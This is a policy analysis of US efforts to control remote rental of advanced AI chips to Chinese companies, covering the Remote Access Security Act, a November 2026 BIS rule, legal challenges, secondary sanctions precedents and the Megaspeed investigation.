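Congress has considered settling the question by statute. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, after a committee approved it by 51 to 0. The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, would add "remote access" to the categories the president may control under ECRA, alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. It would also make companies liable for providing such access without a required licence. The Commerce Secretary would have to keep two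 congressional committees informed of planned regulations but would not need their approval.

The Senate bill, S. 3519, is much narrower and covers only "infrastructure as a service", in which a customer rents machines and runs its own software on them. It leaves out "platform as a service", in which the provider also manages the system on which the customer builds or trains a model, and "software as a service", in which the customer uses a finished program such as a chatbot. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* recommends adding platform as a service, because a Chinese company could otherwise train the same model through a managed service.

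| | House text | Senate bill | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List | Advanced AI chips, with related software and technology |
| Users | Any foreign person, if the Commerce Secretary finds a serious risk in the use | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea | Companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country |
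| Services | Any access over a network | Infrastructure as a service | Computing power above 12,000,000 TPP from a foreign data centre |

The House text could also let BIS control access to American AI models, since a person who uses a chatbot from abroad is using software over a network. IAPS describes a case in which the Commerce Secretary wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export or release two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on the controls on military intelligence and was unclear about whether using a model over the internet counted as an export or release. Anthropic shut off access.

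On 18 November 2026, WilmerHale noted that the bill had not become law. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate after September 2024. Freshfields thought in July that the current bill had a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. Unless both chambers pass the same text before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

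WilmerHale observes that BIS had lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power. The floor debate also weakens BIS's case that it already had that power. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican cosponsor, gave the example of a Chinese firm renting advanced chips in an overseas data centre, and said that under the bill the Commerce Department could require a licence. Ten months later, BIS did almost exactly that without the bill. The bill also inserts "remote access" beside "in-country transfer" throughout ECRA, which suggests that its drafters thought the two were different.

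A court should give this history limited weight. The beliefs of members of Congress in 2026 are poor evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, and bills fail for many reasons. Agencies also ask for express authority to do things they think they can probably do already, to avoid a lawsuit. Even if BIS is right about the November rule, the bill would not be redundant, because it would cover a single user and any controlled item, with no need to show that a chip's end use had changed. Representative Gabe Amo, a Democrat who supported the bill, said only that existing law did not "explicitly" cover remote access.

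Passing the Senate version might even create a new problem for BIS. Country Group D:5 has 22 members, but the Senate bill names only four countries, plus Hong Kong and Macau. An operator with a large customer from one of the other D:5 countries could argue that Congress had considered how far the power should extend and had left that customer out.

### Did the 2023 rule already cover some rentals?

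BIS also claims that some of the rentals described earlier were always unlawful. The 2023 headquarters rule, in section 744.23, requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now says that "for" includes "on behalf of". On this reading, a licence was required if the Chinese company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or if it was the sole or main remote user of the data centre, with more than 50 per cent of the centre's total computing power. BIS adds that "entities in violation of this requirement should submit a voluntary self disclosure".

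The 50 per cent test measures a share of the data centre, so it gives different results from the new threshold. It would cover the Singaporean operator that rented all 4,000 of its chips to one company in Beijing, but not an operator that rented 40,000 of its 100,000 chips to ByteDance, although ByteDance would have ten times as much computing power. If the Singaporean operator had bought its servers for local customers and found the Beijing tenant a year later, the original export would not have been "for" that tenant, and BIS would have to rely on the doubtful idea that the lease was a transfer.

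The objection to this reading is that companies had no fair notice of it. US law bars agencies from punishing a company for breaking a rule it could not reasonably have understood. National Law Review notes that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention delivering computing power as a service, and Morrison Foerster call BIS's assertions about past data centres "contestable". BIS's own conduct supports this objection. In 2023 it asked the public what it should do about cloud customers, and its May 2025 guidance on training models for Chinese firms applied only where a company knew of a weapons or military-intelligence use. Nvidia said publicly in March 2026 that the cluster planned for ByteDance in Malaysia complied with the rules, although it would be a clear case under the 50 per cent test if ByteDance took most of the site.

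BIS can reasonably reply that "for an entity" is naturally wider than "to an entity", and that a data centre built to one Chinese company's order is in an ordinary sense built for it. BIS also said in 2023 that it was worried about Chinese firms training AI models in overseas data centres, and its 2009 letter was about shared machines, not a whole cluster for one tenant. A company in doubt could have asked for an advisory opinion. The May 2026 guidance also directed companies to the voluntary disclosure procedure, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* points out, though the guidance did not mention remote access.

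The reply makes the reading plausible, but it does not show that companies had notice of it. An operator in 2024 could not have worked out a figure of 50 per cent from the phrase "for an entity". In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham*, a 2012 case about overtime pay for drug company salespeople, the Supreme Court refused to defer to a new official interpretation that would have imposed heavy liability for an industry's long-standing and open practice. BIS would face a similar difficulty if it tried to fine an ordinary operator for a lease signed in 2024. It would have a better case against a company that bought servers on a Chinese tenant's instructions and with the tenant's money, because that looks much more like buying on the tenant's behalf.

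The claim has consequences even if BIS never fines anyone. The EAR forbid people to use or service an item they know was supplied unlawfully, so an operator that discloses a past violation may be admitting that it should not be running its own chips. In May 2026 BIS promised that existing data centres could keep using their chips, even those that arrived without a valid licence, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. But the promise depends on operators otherwise complying with the EAR, and BIS can withdraw it. An operator applying for a licence within the 90 days faces a similar risk, since its application may reveal that one Chinese tenant has been using most of the site.

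### Could a company challenge the rule in court?

Companies normally challenge a federal regulation under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a court set aside a rule that goes beyond the statute, lacks a reasoned explanation or was issued without required public comment. ECRA exempts BIS's actions under it from most of that act, including the parts on public comment and judicial review. BIS could therefore put the November rule into force before taking comments, and a court could not strike it down merely because BIS explained it badly.

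A company can still claim that BIS acted entirely outside its legal powers or violated the Constitution. The first kind of claim rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that ECRA did not allow BIS to put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company would have to show that BIS had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute, and that it was unlikely to do so. The Supreme Court described this kind of review in similarly narrow terms in a 2025 case about nuclear waste.

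By that standard, the controls on new shipments would almost certainly survive. The requirement for existing leases is more vulnerable to challenge, but ECRA does not expressly forbid BIS to treat serving a Chinese customer as an end use. A challenger would have to argue from the statute's structure and from the bill that Congress did not pass. Those arguments may show that BIS has the worse reading without showing that it broke a clear limit. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision that judges should interpret statutes without deferring to agencies may not help the challenger much, because it rested on the same act from which ECRA exempts BIS.

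A company could get a fuller hearing by waiting for BIS to act against it. BIS must offer a hearing before imposing a civil penalty. In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove a wilful violation in court, where the defendant can argue that the rule never lawfully covered its conduct. Few companies would choose this route, because they might be unable to buy American chips long before a judge ruled, and could owe large fines if they lost.

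American chip suppliers and cloud companies could most easily show that the rule harms them. Foreign operators and Chinese tenants could also try to sue, as the Esquel case shows, but a foreign company with no presence or property in the United States may not be able to claim constitutional protections such as fair notice. The companies with the best cases also have the most to lose by suing, because they need BIS to approve their other licence applications. No lawsuit against the rule appears to have been reported by early December 2026. A company that was refused a licence would have a more concrete injury to sue over.

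### What emergency powers could add

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) offers a different legal basis. Once the president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, he can use the act to regulate or prohibit the use of property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and transactions involving that property. This wording covers services much more clearly than ECRA's does. In 2024, the Treasury used IEEPA to bar Americans from supplying certain cloud-based business software to Russia.

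IEEPA could support a ban on American companies renting chips to Chinese customers, including from data centres inside the United States, which the November rule leaves out. Whether it could apply to a Singaporean operator is less certain, because the act requires a person or property subject to US jurisdiction. The government could argue that a chip covered by the EAR is such property. This argument has some precedent, since the EAR rested on IEEPA for most of the time between 2001 and 2018, after an older export statute had lapsed, and the regulations applied to foreign re-exporters throughout.

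In exchange, the government would give up some protection from the courts. IEEPA has no general exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act, so companies could ask a judge to review an agency's regulations under that law. The Supreme Court also held in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, which shows that the Court will enforce IEEPA's limits. However, a ban on a transaction is much closer than a tariff to the powers IEEPA lists.

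IEEPA also allows the president to freeze a foreign company's assets in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it. He could do that to a Singaporean operator without first proving that its lease transferred anything.

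## What are secondary sanctions, and how well have they worked elsewhere?

Secondary sanctions would allow the United States to punish a Singaporean data centre operator for serving a Chinese company even if the operator had broken no US law. As of early December 2026, Washington does not appear to have imposed or formally proposed any such sanctions over rented computing power. It has used them over oil, weapons parts and banking, with mixed results. Large banks that needed dollars often complied within months, while small banks and refineries with little American business carried on, and some of the trade moved to them.

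### Primary sanctions, secondary sanctions and export controls

A primary sanction binds people and companies under US jurisdiction. When the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) blocks a foreign company, Americans must freeze any of the company's property they hold and stop dealing with it. They also may not help a foreigner deal with the company in ways they could not themselves, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers.

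Foreigners can break primary sanctions too. *US Persons*, a guide by the law firm Willkie, explains that a foreign company is liable if it causes an American to violate them. In 2017 CSE Global, a Singaporean engineering company, and a subsidiary agreed to pay OFAC about $12 million over work on Iranian energy projects. The subsidiary had paid its suppliers in dollars from an account in Singapore, and the payments had passed through American banks.

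CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, says secondary sanctions target ordinary commerce that has no US connection and may be legal where it takes place. Foreign companies must choose between doing business with the United States and doing business with the target. Usage of the term varies, however. The Congressional Research Service's *Sanctions Primer* notes that no single US statute defines "sanctions", and the Atlantic Council's *Secondary Sanctions’ Implications and the Transatlantic Relationship* (2019) mentions disagreement over what makes them "secondary".

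An export control applies to an item wherever it goes, so Washington would regard fining a Malaysian company for reselling an Nvidia server to Shanghai without a licence as ordinary enforcement. The table applies these distinctions to four cases.

| Case | When existing US rules apply | When a penalty would be a secondary sanction |
|---|---|---|
| An American cloud company rents chips to a banned Chinese customer | Primary sanctions apply if OFAC has blocked the customer; the November 2026 rule applies to large rentals from abroad | Never, because the company is American |
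| A Singaporean operator rents Nvidia chips to a Chinese company | The November 2026 rule applies above its threshold | If the rental is lawful, for example because it covers only 500 H100s |
| The same operator rents out Huawei chips | Export controls may apply if the chips' manufacture broke US rules | If the chips have no unlawful history and fall outside the EAR |
| A Singaporean bank lends to the operator | Export controls apply if the bank knowingly finances chips involved in a violation; primary sanctions apply if it sends a blocked company's dollars through New York | If neither the operator nor the payment has broken a US rule |

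US export controls may apply to a Singaporean operator that rents out Huawei's Ascend AI chips, even though Huawei designs them in China. On 13 May 2025 BIS said that Chinese companies had probably designed or made such chips in violation of those controls. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids anyone, American or foreign, to deal with an item knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it.

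Law firms differ on how far the guidance goes. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) says it amounts to a worldwide ban on using, selling, financing or servicing three Ascend models. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) reports the more cautious wording that using them "risks violating" the prohibition. Wiley's version fits better with BIS's use of a presumption, which an operator could rebut by showing that BIS had authorised the chips. If the presumption holds, the chips are subject to the EAR, and renting them to a Chinese company on a large scale would probably also require a licence under the November 2026 rule.

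General Prohibition 10 covers financing, so it applies to the bank too. A Singaporean bank that lends money for servers, knowing that the operator will rent them out in breach of the rule, may be violating the EAR. If the operator has a licence or stays below the threshold, the bank has not violated the EAR, and punishing it would be a true secondary sanction.

### The tools

Blocking is the harshest tool, because it would bar Americans from selling chips to the operator, licensing software to it, lending to it or renting its servers. According to an account of enforcement on Mondaq, OFAC's powers come from IEEPA (the emergency powers act), CAATSA (a 2017 sanctions act) and orders on particular countries.

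OFAC can often also block those who help a blocked company. JD Supra's *Secondary Sanctions Can Prove Tricky for Both U.S. and Non-U.S. Companies* describes the North Korea programme, under which OFAC may block foreigners who give a listed party material or technological support, goods or services. A similar order on Chinese AI companies would cover computing time as a service, so the government would not have to argue that a data-centre operator had transferred a chip.

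A narrower tool cuts a foreign bank off from its correspondent accounts, which it holds at American banks to make and receive dollar payments. Banks in Asia normally use such accounts to settle dollar payments with each other. FREE Policy Briefs, a series by a network of economics institutes, describes a bank without them as locked out of the dollar economy. The bank can still lend in Singapore dollars, but it is nearly useless to a customer that buys American servers.

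BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites ECRA's authority for a list of foreign persons "determined to be a threat" to US national security and foreign policy. Using that authority requires neither a declared emergency nor a proven violation. Unlike blocking, a listing does not freeze the company's bank accounts. A listing is legally an export control, but when BIS lists an operator for a lawful rental, the operator faces much the same choice as under a secondary sanction.

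Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew criticism because BIS had not used this power to list Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

### The operator, its bank or its customer?

The operator is legally the easiest target. BIS and the other agencies on its committee could put it on the Entity List without an order from the president. To block it, the president would need an order under IEEPA tying the sanction to a declared emergency. President Biden declared one in August 2023 over China's progress in semiconductors, AI and quantum computing, and used it to restrict American investment there. A new order could build on that emergency or declare another.

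The order would also have to specify what it penalised. Rathbone and Egan point out in *Coping with the US secondary sanctions tsunami* that the target can be a person, a sector or an activity. The president could therefore threaten to sanction operators that rent more than a certain amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, without first blocking ByteDance or Alibaba.

Threatening the banks could affect many operators at once, since one bank may finance several data centres. The president could copy the December 2023 order on Russia, described below. But a loan usually pays for a building or cluster that can serve many tenants, so the president would have to specify how much Chinese use made the loan punishable. The president would also have to decide whether to cover loans signed before the new order. A bank also knows less than the operator about what tenants are doing,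 and even the operator's violations would be hard to detect.

Blocking the Chinese customer would make it dangerous for any operator or bank to serve that customer, but it would also have much larger side effects. Alibaba's shares, for example, trade in New York, and many American companies sell through its websites or buy from its merchants. The Treasury could limit the damage by forbidding only the supply of computing power, as it has limited some sanctions on Russia to particular kinds of finance. China also has its own rules against complying with foreign sanctions.

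IEEPA also does not let the president restrict the exchange of "informational materials". In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on that exception when they stopped the first Trump administration from restricting TikTok. A Chinese developer could argue that training data and model weights are informational materials too. The government would reply that it was restricting the use of machines, just as it restricts other services. That reply seems stronger for a training cluster than it was for a video app, but no court appears to have tested it.

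### What BIS has threatened

In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It listed several possible consequences:

- import restrictions;
- new licence requirements for advanced chips;
- a lower status for the country in the US export control system;
- Entity List designations and temporary export prohibitions for foreigners involved in the evasion.

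The measures against companies would be ordinary enforcement if the companies had violated the rule. The measures against a country are closer to secondary sanctions, because they would hurt exporters and chip buyers who had nothing to do with the evasion. BIS has not explained what it means to tolerate evasion. Ignoring forged customs papers might count as tolerating evasion, but it is less clear whether Malaysia would be doing so merely because its law lets data centres choose their tenants.

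BIS could tighten licensing on its own authority. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that when BIS reviews shipments to the five newly restricted countries, it will consider how well each country's export controls work and how much its officials cooperate. BIS can therefore pressure Malaysia through individual licence decisions without announcing a penalty.

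Import restrictions would need another legal basis. The nearest precedent is the 25 per cent tariff that President Trump added to Indian goods under IEEPA in August 2025 because India was buying Russian oil. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, so the president can no longer use it to impose them. Other trade laws generally require an investigation before the president can impose lasting restrictions.

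The consequences BIS listed do not include asset freezes or measures against banks. The Treasury helped to write the rule and runs the government's main sanctions programmes, so the choice to rely on export controls was probably deliberate. The measures then before Congress were also export controls. Wen (2026) reported in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that lawmakers wanted to add several to the annual defence bill.

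### Iranian oil

The United States has used secondary sanctions longest against Iran. A law of December 2011 threatened to cut off the US accounts of foreign banks that settled oil payments with Iran's central bank, but exempted banks from countries that significantly reduced their purchases of Iranian oil. Later orders covered more kinds of business. *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (2021) lists a July 2012 order against foreign institutions involved in Iranian energy and petrochemical deals, and a June 2013 order against those dealing in rials or with Iran's car industry.

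Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to a little over 1 million in 2013, according to the US Energy Information Administration. The threat of secondary sanctions does not explain all of the fall, because the European Union imposed its own ban on Iranian oil in 2012. The behaviour of Asian buyers is better evidence of the threat's effect. China, for example, had no embargo of its own, but its customs data show that it cut purchases by about a fifth in 2012.

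That year the Treasury also cut off the Bank of Kunlun, a small Chinese bank owned by the state oil company CNPC, from the US financial system for serving Iranian banks. Kunlun had little American business to lose and went on handling Iranian payments for years. China's larger banks could then avoid sanctions by leaving the risky trade to Kunlun, which the United States had already punished.

The pattern recurred after President Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018. Tanker-tracking companies estimate that Iranian exports fell to a few hundred thousand barrels a day by 2020, then recovered to about 1.5 million in 2024, with roughly 90 per cent going to China. China's big state oil companies had largely stopped buying. USCC's *China's Facilitation of Sanctions and Export Control Evasion* (2025), a report for Congress, says that independent refineries that wanted cheap oil took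 their place, with old tankers with obscure owners carrying the oil and regional banks handling the payments. The report also says that China knowingly misreports the oil's origin in its customs data, so official statistics cannot show the size of the trade.

The threats forced Iran to sell its oil at a discount, but they did not keep exports low once a separate set of buyers, ships and banks had formed.

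### The December 2023 order and Chinese banks

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments banned exports that had made up 36 per cent of Russia's pre-war imports by value. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) used Russian customs records to compare changes in sanctioned and unsanctioned imports. Sanctioned imports fell by 55 per cent, but by only 27 per cent after allowing for goods rerouted through other countries.

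Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, found an even larger offset in trade data reported by exporters. EU exports of sanctioned goods to Russia fell by $20.2 billion in 2022. Increased exports from China, India, Turkey and countries around the Caspian Sea offset about half of that fall in 2022 and nearly all of it in 2023. Most of the increase seems to have been goods from other suppliers, with limited evidence that European goods were passing through these countries. Ito measures these substitutes by sale value, so higher prices could hide a fall in the quantity Russia received.

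Much of this trade was in yuan or roubles and did not pass through an American bank, so primary sanctions could not stop the payments. Executive Order 14114, signed on 22 December 2023, let the Treasury cut off or block any foreign bank that handled a significant transaction for Russia's military-industrial base, whatever the currency. The Treasury did not have to prove that the bank knew what the payment was for. In June 2024 it widened its definition of the military-industrial base to cover everyone blocked under its main Russia programme, including Russia's largest banks.

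Chinese banks reacted before the Treasury had punished any of them. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 20/2024* (2024), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cites press reports that three of China's largest state banks were refusing payments from sanctioned Russian companies. Banks demanded extensive documents for other payments, some of which were slow, and some Russian firms began paying through third countries. The Moscow Times (2024) concluded that the order had at least significantly reduced the opportunity to avoid sanctions by using yuan and roubles.

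Chinese exports to Russia were 15.7 per cent lower in March 2024 than a year earlier, according to customs figures reported by Newsweek. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because March 2023 was an unusually strong month. Over the whole of 2024, exports rose by about 4 per cent, according to Chinese customs. The order disrupted payments for all kinds of goods, but it did not reduce total trade for long.

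Smaller banks took over some of the business, but IntelliNews' *US financial sanctions on Russia are working* reports that those near the Russian border tried to replace the large banks and lacked the capacity. OSW, a Polish research centre, found that the threat of secondary sanctions did most damage to China's most international banks and increased interest in slower payment methods. B4Ukraine, a coalition of civil society groups, asked in April 2025 whether fear of these sanctions had also pushed some Chinese exports through Central Asia.

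The clearest sudden change was in India. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) covers 50 kinds of goods that Western governments consider critical to Russia's weapons. India's reported exports to Russia of one group, which includes electronic components and navigation equipment, rose from between $1 million and $10 million in a typical month of 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. A senior US Treasury official had reportedly written to the Indian Banks' Association in July 2024 with an implied threat, and by September these exports had fallen to $7 million.

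The fall is too steep to look like an ordinary market change, and the letter is the best available explanation. But August's exports were higher than June's, so the threat took at least a month to work, and there is no unthreatened group of Indian exporters to compare. Malaysia's exports of bearings, optical parts and similar goods to Russia fell similarly, from a peak of $20 million in August 2024 to under $1 million in most months of 2025. A government under pressure also has a reason to hide such trade, and Risinger and colleagues warn that their data undercount it.

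They find that the value of Russia's total imports of the 50 kinds of goods was down by more than half for an extended period, and that China now supplies about 75 per cent of reported exports of these goods to Russia. This does not necessarily contradict Ito's finding of a nearly complete offset, since he studied a much broader set of products.

The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) reports a BOFIT study which found that the prices of export-controlled Chinese goods shipped to Russia rose by 87 per cent on average between 2021 and 2024, while the prices of similar goods shipped elsewhere rose by 9 per cent. A fixed Russian budget therefore bought only a little over half as much of these goods in 2024 as in 2021. The study covers the combined effect of war and sanctions, so it cannot show how much of the increase came from the December 2023 order.

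Funke and Wende, in *The limited effectiveness of sanctions on Russia*, tried to separate the effects of the policies using an economic model that includes re-exports and other workarounds. They conclude that targeted secondary export bans reduced Russia's imports of critical technology. Their result depends on how well the model represents those workarounds, but it is consistent with the economist Ribakova's (2025) testimony to a congressional commission that the threat of secondary sanctions had significantly hindered payments and trade between China and Russia.

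### ZTE in 2018

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone networks and handsets, shows what can happen to a large company that loses American supplies. In March 2017 it admitted shipping American equipment to Iran illegally and agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. BIS also imposed a seven-year denial order barring ZTE from buying anything subject to the EAR, but suspended it on condition that ZTE kept to the settlement.

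On 15 April 2018 BIS activated the order. ZTE had falsely told the government that it had disciplined the employees responsible, when it had paid most of them their full bonuses. Its phones and network equipment relied on chips from American companies such as Qualcomm, and it could not replace them quickly. On 9 May, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped.

President Trump intervened after an appeal from China's president, Xi Jinping. Under a new settlement in June, ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and accepted compliance monitors chosen by BIS. BIS lifted the ban in July. ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion) that year.

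ZTE was banned for breaking rules attached to American goods, so the ban was not a secondary sanction, but it is the closest of the three precedents to the data centre problem. An operator in Johor that plans to expand with Nvidia chips depends on American suppliers much as ZTE did. An operator that already has its chips is less exposed at first, because they would keep working after a BIS order, but it would need spare parts, software support and eventually newer chips.

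### Why threats worked on some companies and not others

The threat of secondary sanctions works best when a company has much more to lose in the United States than it gains from the target. China's largest banks settle payments for companies worldwide, and Russian business was a small part of their income. The Swiss commodity trader Gunvor withdrew its bid for the foreign assets of Lukoil, a Russian oil company, when it saw a risk of sanctions, according to FREE Policy Briefs. Bank of Kunlun and China's independent refineries had more to gain from doing business with sanctions targets than they had to lose in the United States.

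By that standard, an independent Singaporean operator with tenants from several countries would probably give up a Chinese tenant rather than lose Nvidia chips and dollar loans. An operator that depends on one Chinese customer for most of its revenue might keep it, because losing that customer could be as damaging as the sanction. DayOne, for example, gets most of its revenue from a company resembling ByteDance. A Chinese owner could also set up a company specifically to take the sanctions risk, as Chinese oil buyers did.

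The threat must also be believable. Edward Fishman, a former Treasury official quoted in Deccan Herald, says many companies have defied such threats, but asks whether Washington wants to strain its relations with China or the United Arab Emirates. Sanctions on a major Chinese bank could leave American importers unable to pay the factories that supply them. In January 2025, when the Treasury punished a bank for helping Russia's defence industry, it chose Keremet, a small bank in Kyrgyzstan. CEPA, a Washington think tank, later warned that new American sanctions designations over Russia had slowed to "an inconsistent trickle".

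Choosing the wrong target can force Washington to lift its sanctions. In September 2019 the Treasury blocked two subsidiaries of the Chinese shipping group COSCO for carrying Iranian oil. One ran a large tanker fleet, so oil traders rushed to find other ships and freight rates rose sharply around the world. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on that subsidiary four months later. Blocking one data centre operator would do less damage to world trade, but the operator may also host American cloud companies, local banks or government services that cannot move quickly.

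### The objection from international law

International law generally lets a state make rules for people on its territory and for its own nationals elsewhere. It also allows some rules for foreigners whose conduct abroad has serious effects on the state or threatens its security. A Singaporean company that rents Chinese-made chips to a Chinese company is neither on US territory nor a US national, and critics say an ordinary commercial lease is too remote a threat to justify applying US rules to it. On this view, US sanctions on the company interfere with Singapore's right to decide what its own companies may do.

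Defenders reply that a secondary sanction restricts whom American banks and suppliers may deal with, and does not order the Singaporean company to do anything. They add that a state has no general duty to keep its market open to everyone. The International Court of Justice gave this argument some support in 1986, when it held that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua did not violate the customary rule against intervention in another state's affairs. However, that embargo was a primary sanction and did not punish third countries for trading with Nicaragua.

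Critics answer that the choice is hardly free if a bank cannot survive without dollars. The argument from choice still seems adequate to justify refusing to sell chips or maintain an account. It is weaker as a justification for freezing property that a foreign company already owns, and weaker still for fining the company over conduct with no US link. Treaties can also limit what a state may do to its trading partners. Import restrictions on Singapore or Malaysia could breach World Trade Organization (WTO) rules unless a national security exception applied. The United States says that it alone can judge whether that exception applies to it, but WTO panels have rejected this position.

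Some of the same objections apply to export controls. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, so their American origin gave the United States no authority over the Europeans who held them. A Dutch court ordered one company to deliver despite the ban, and President Reagan lifted the restrictions that November.

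The usual American answer is that a foreign buyer accepts US conditions when it buys a controlled item. This argument is fairly convincing for an operator that buys Nvidia chips now, because the seller must tell it about the restriction on Chinese tenants. It is much less convincing for one that bought chips in 2024, when BIS's published advice was that renting out computing power was a service outside the EAR.

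## Why would it be hard to catch a data centre serving a restricted customer?

The US government can't punish an operator for serving a restricted customer until it finds out. Most of the evidence is in the files of the operator and its tenant, outside the United States, and renting out a chip creates no customs record. BIS can probably identify the tenants of the largest clusters, which cost billions of dollars and involve many suppliers and lenders. It is much less likely to notice a rental just above the November 2026 rule's threshold. Building a case can be hard even against a conspicuous company. American officials have been investigating Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, since 2024, but by early December 2026 they had not publicly established where its chips went or who used them.

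### What officials would have to show

Suppose BIS suspects that an operator in Johor is renting 1,000 H100s to a company in Beijing through a reseller. It would have to establish where the chips are, who is renting them, who owns the renter, how much computing power the renter has and what the renter is using it for. The standard of proof depends on the penalty. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but BIS can put a company on the Entity List if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company has acted against US interests.

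The chips' location is the easiest of these to check. The operator knows where its servers are, the supplier knows where it delivered them, and an inspector can compare serial numbers. BIS loses track when a buyer moves or resells servers without telling anyone. Until November 2026, one Malaysian company could usually sell servers to another without a US licence, so BIS would not normally learn of the sale.

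An operator can check its contracts, invoices and incoming payments to identify a customer, without reading anything the customer computes. But if the customer is a reseller, the operator may know only the reseller's name. Tang and Tran's memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), cites reports that Chinese users have rented from cloud companies through intermediaries that hid their identities. BIS can make disclosure a condition of future chip supplies, but it has no power to search an office in Kuala Lumpur.

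A tenant's ownership is harder for everyone to trace. A company register usually names only the immediate shareholder, which may be a holding company in another country with its own register. The operator can ask the tenant for documents about the owners further up, but neither the operator nor BIS can easily discover a private agreement under which one person holds shares for another.

The operator has very good evidence of whether a customer is above the threshold. Tang and Tran point out that cloud companies already meter usage for billing, and an operator that leases out a whole cluster knows how many chips are in it. But BIS does not receive the bills, and an operator may not realise that several accounts belong to one customer.

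The purpose of the computing now matters mainly because of the exclusion for recommender systems. An operator can measure power use and the traffic between chips, which may distinguish steady training from inference that rises and falls with user demand. But training a system to rank videos can look much like training a language model, so the operator might have to inspect the customer's programs to tell them apart.

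American intelligence agencies may learn some of this by other means, such as intercepted messages, but may be unwilling to reveal their sources in court.

### Why oil and money are easier to follow

A tanker carrying Iranian oil has to cross open water, where satellites can photograph it, and customs officers record the cargo when it lands. Traders falsify those records, but investigators can compare them with the photographs. A dollar payment usually passes through an American bank, which US authorities can order to produce its records.

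Customs records track a server only until it arrives. An operator renting out the chips can then replace a Norwegian tenant with a Chinese one, and only encrypted data crosses a border. The rent leaves a bank record, and for thousands of chips the payments are large and regular. But they may be in yuan or Singapore dollars rather than US dollars, and a bank that receives a reseller's payment for "cloud services" does not learn who used the chips.

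Public trade records show only a small part of even the illegal hardware trade. C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, together worth about $13.4 million. It counted only chips named in the documents, and says its figures almost certainly understate the total. Epoch AI's median estimate of all chips smuggled to China implies a trade worth billions of dollars.

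### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed began as the Singapore arm of 7Road, a Chinese games and cloud company with state-backed investors, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. It took its present name in March 2023. By November 2025, its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other buyer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*.

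Officials have suspected the company of smuggling chips to China. Its data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia also appeared to serve Chinese customers remotely, which US law did not clearly forbid at the time.

The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Commerce Department officials had visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in September 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in its boxes. This worried the officials because a company can show boxed equipment to inspectors and then ship it elsewhere, but they had no proof that Megaspeed had done so. Nvidia said that it had no evidence of smuggling, and that its own compliance team had found that Megaspeed's owner was based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders.

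C4ADS was less reassured and described a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Both accounts could be accurate if Nvidia looked at the immediate owners and C4ADS looked at the owners behind them, but neither shows who controls the company.

Singapore's police and customs service opened their own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations in Megaspeed's server purchases. In May, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The US Justice Department later took the lead in the criminal investigation. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) takes this account from a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice Departments issued on 16 November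 2026.

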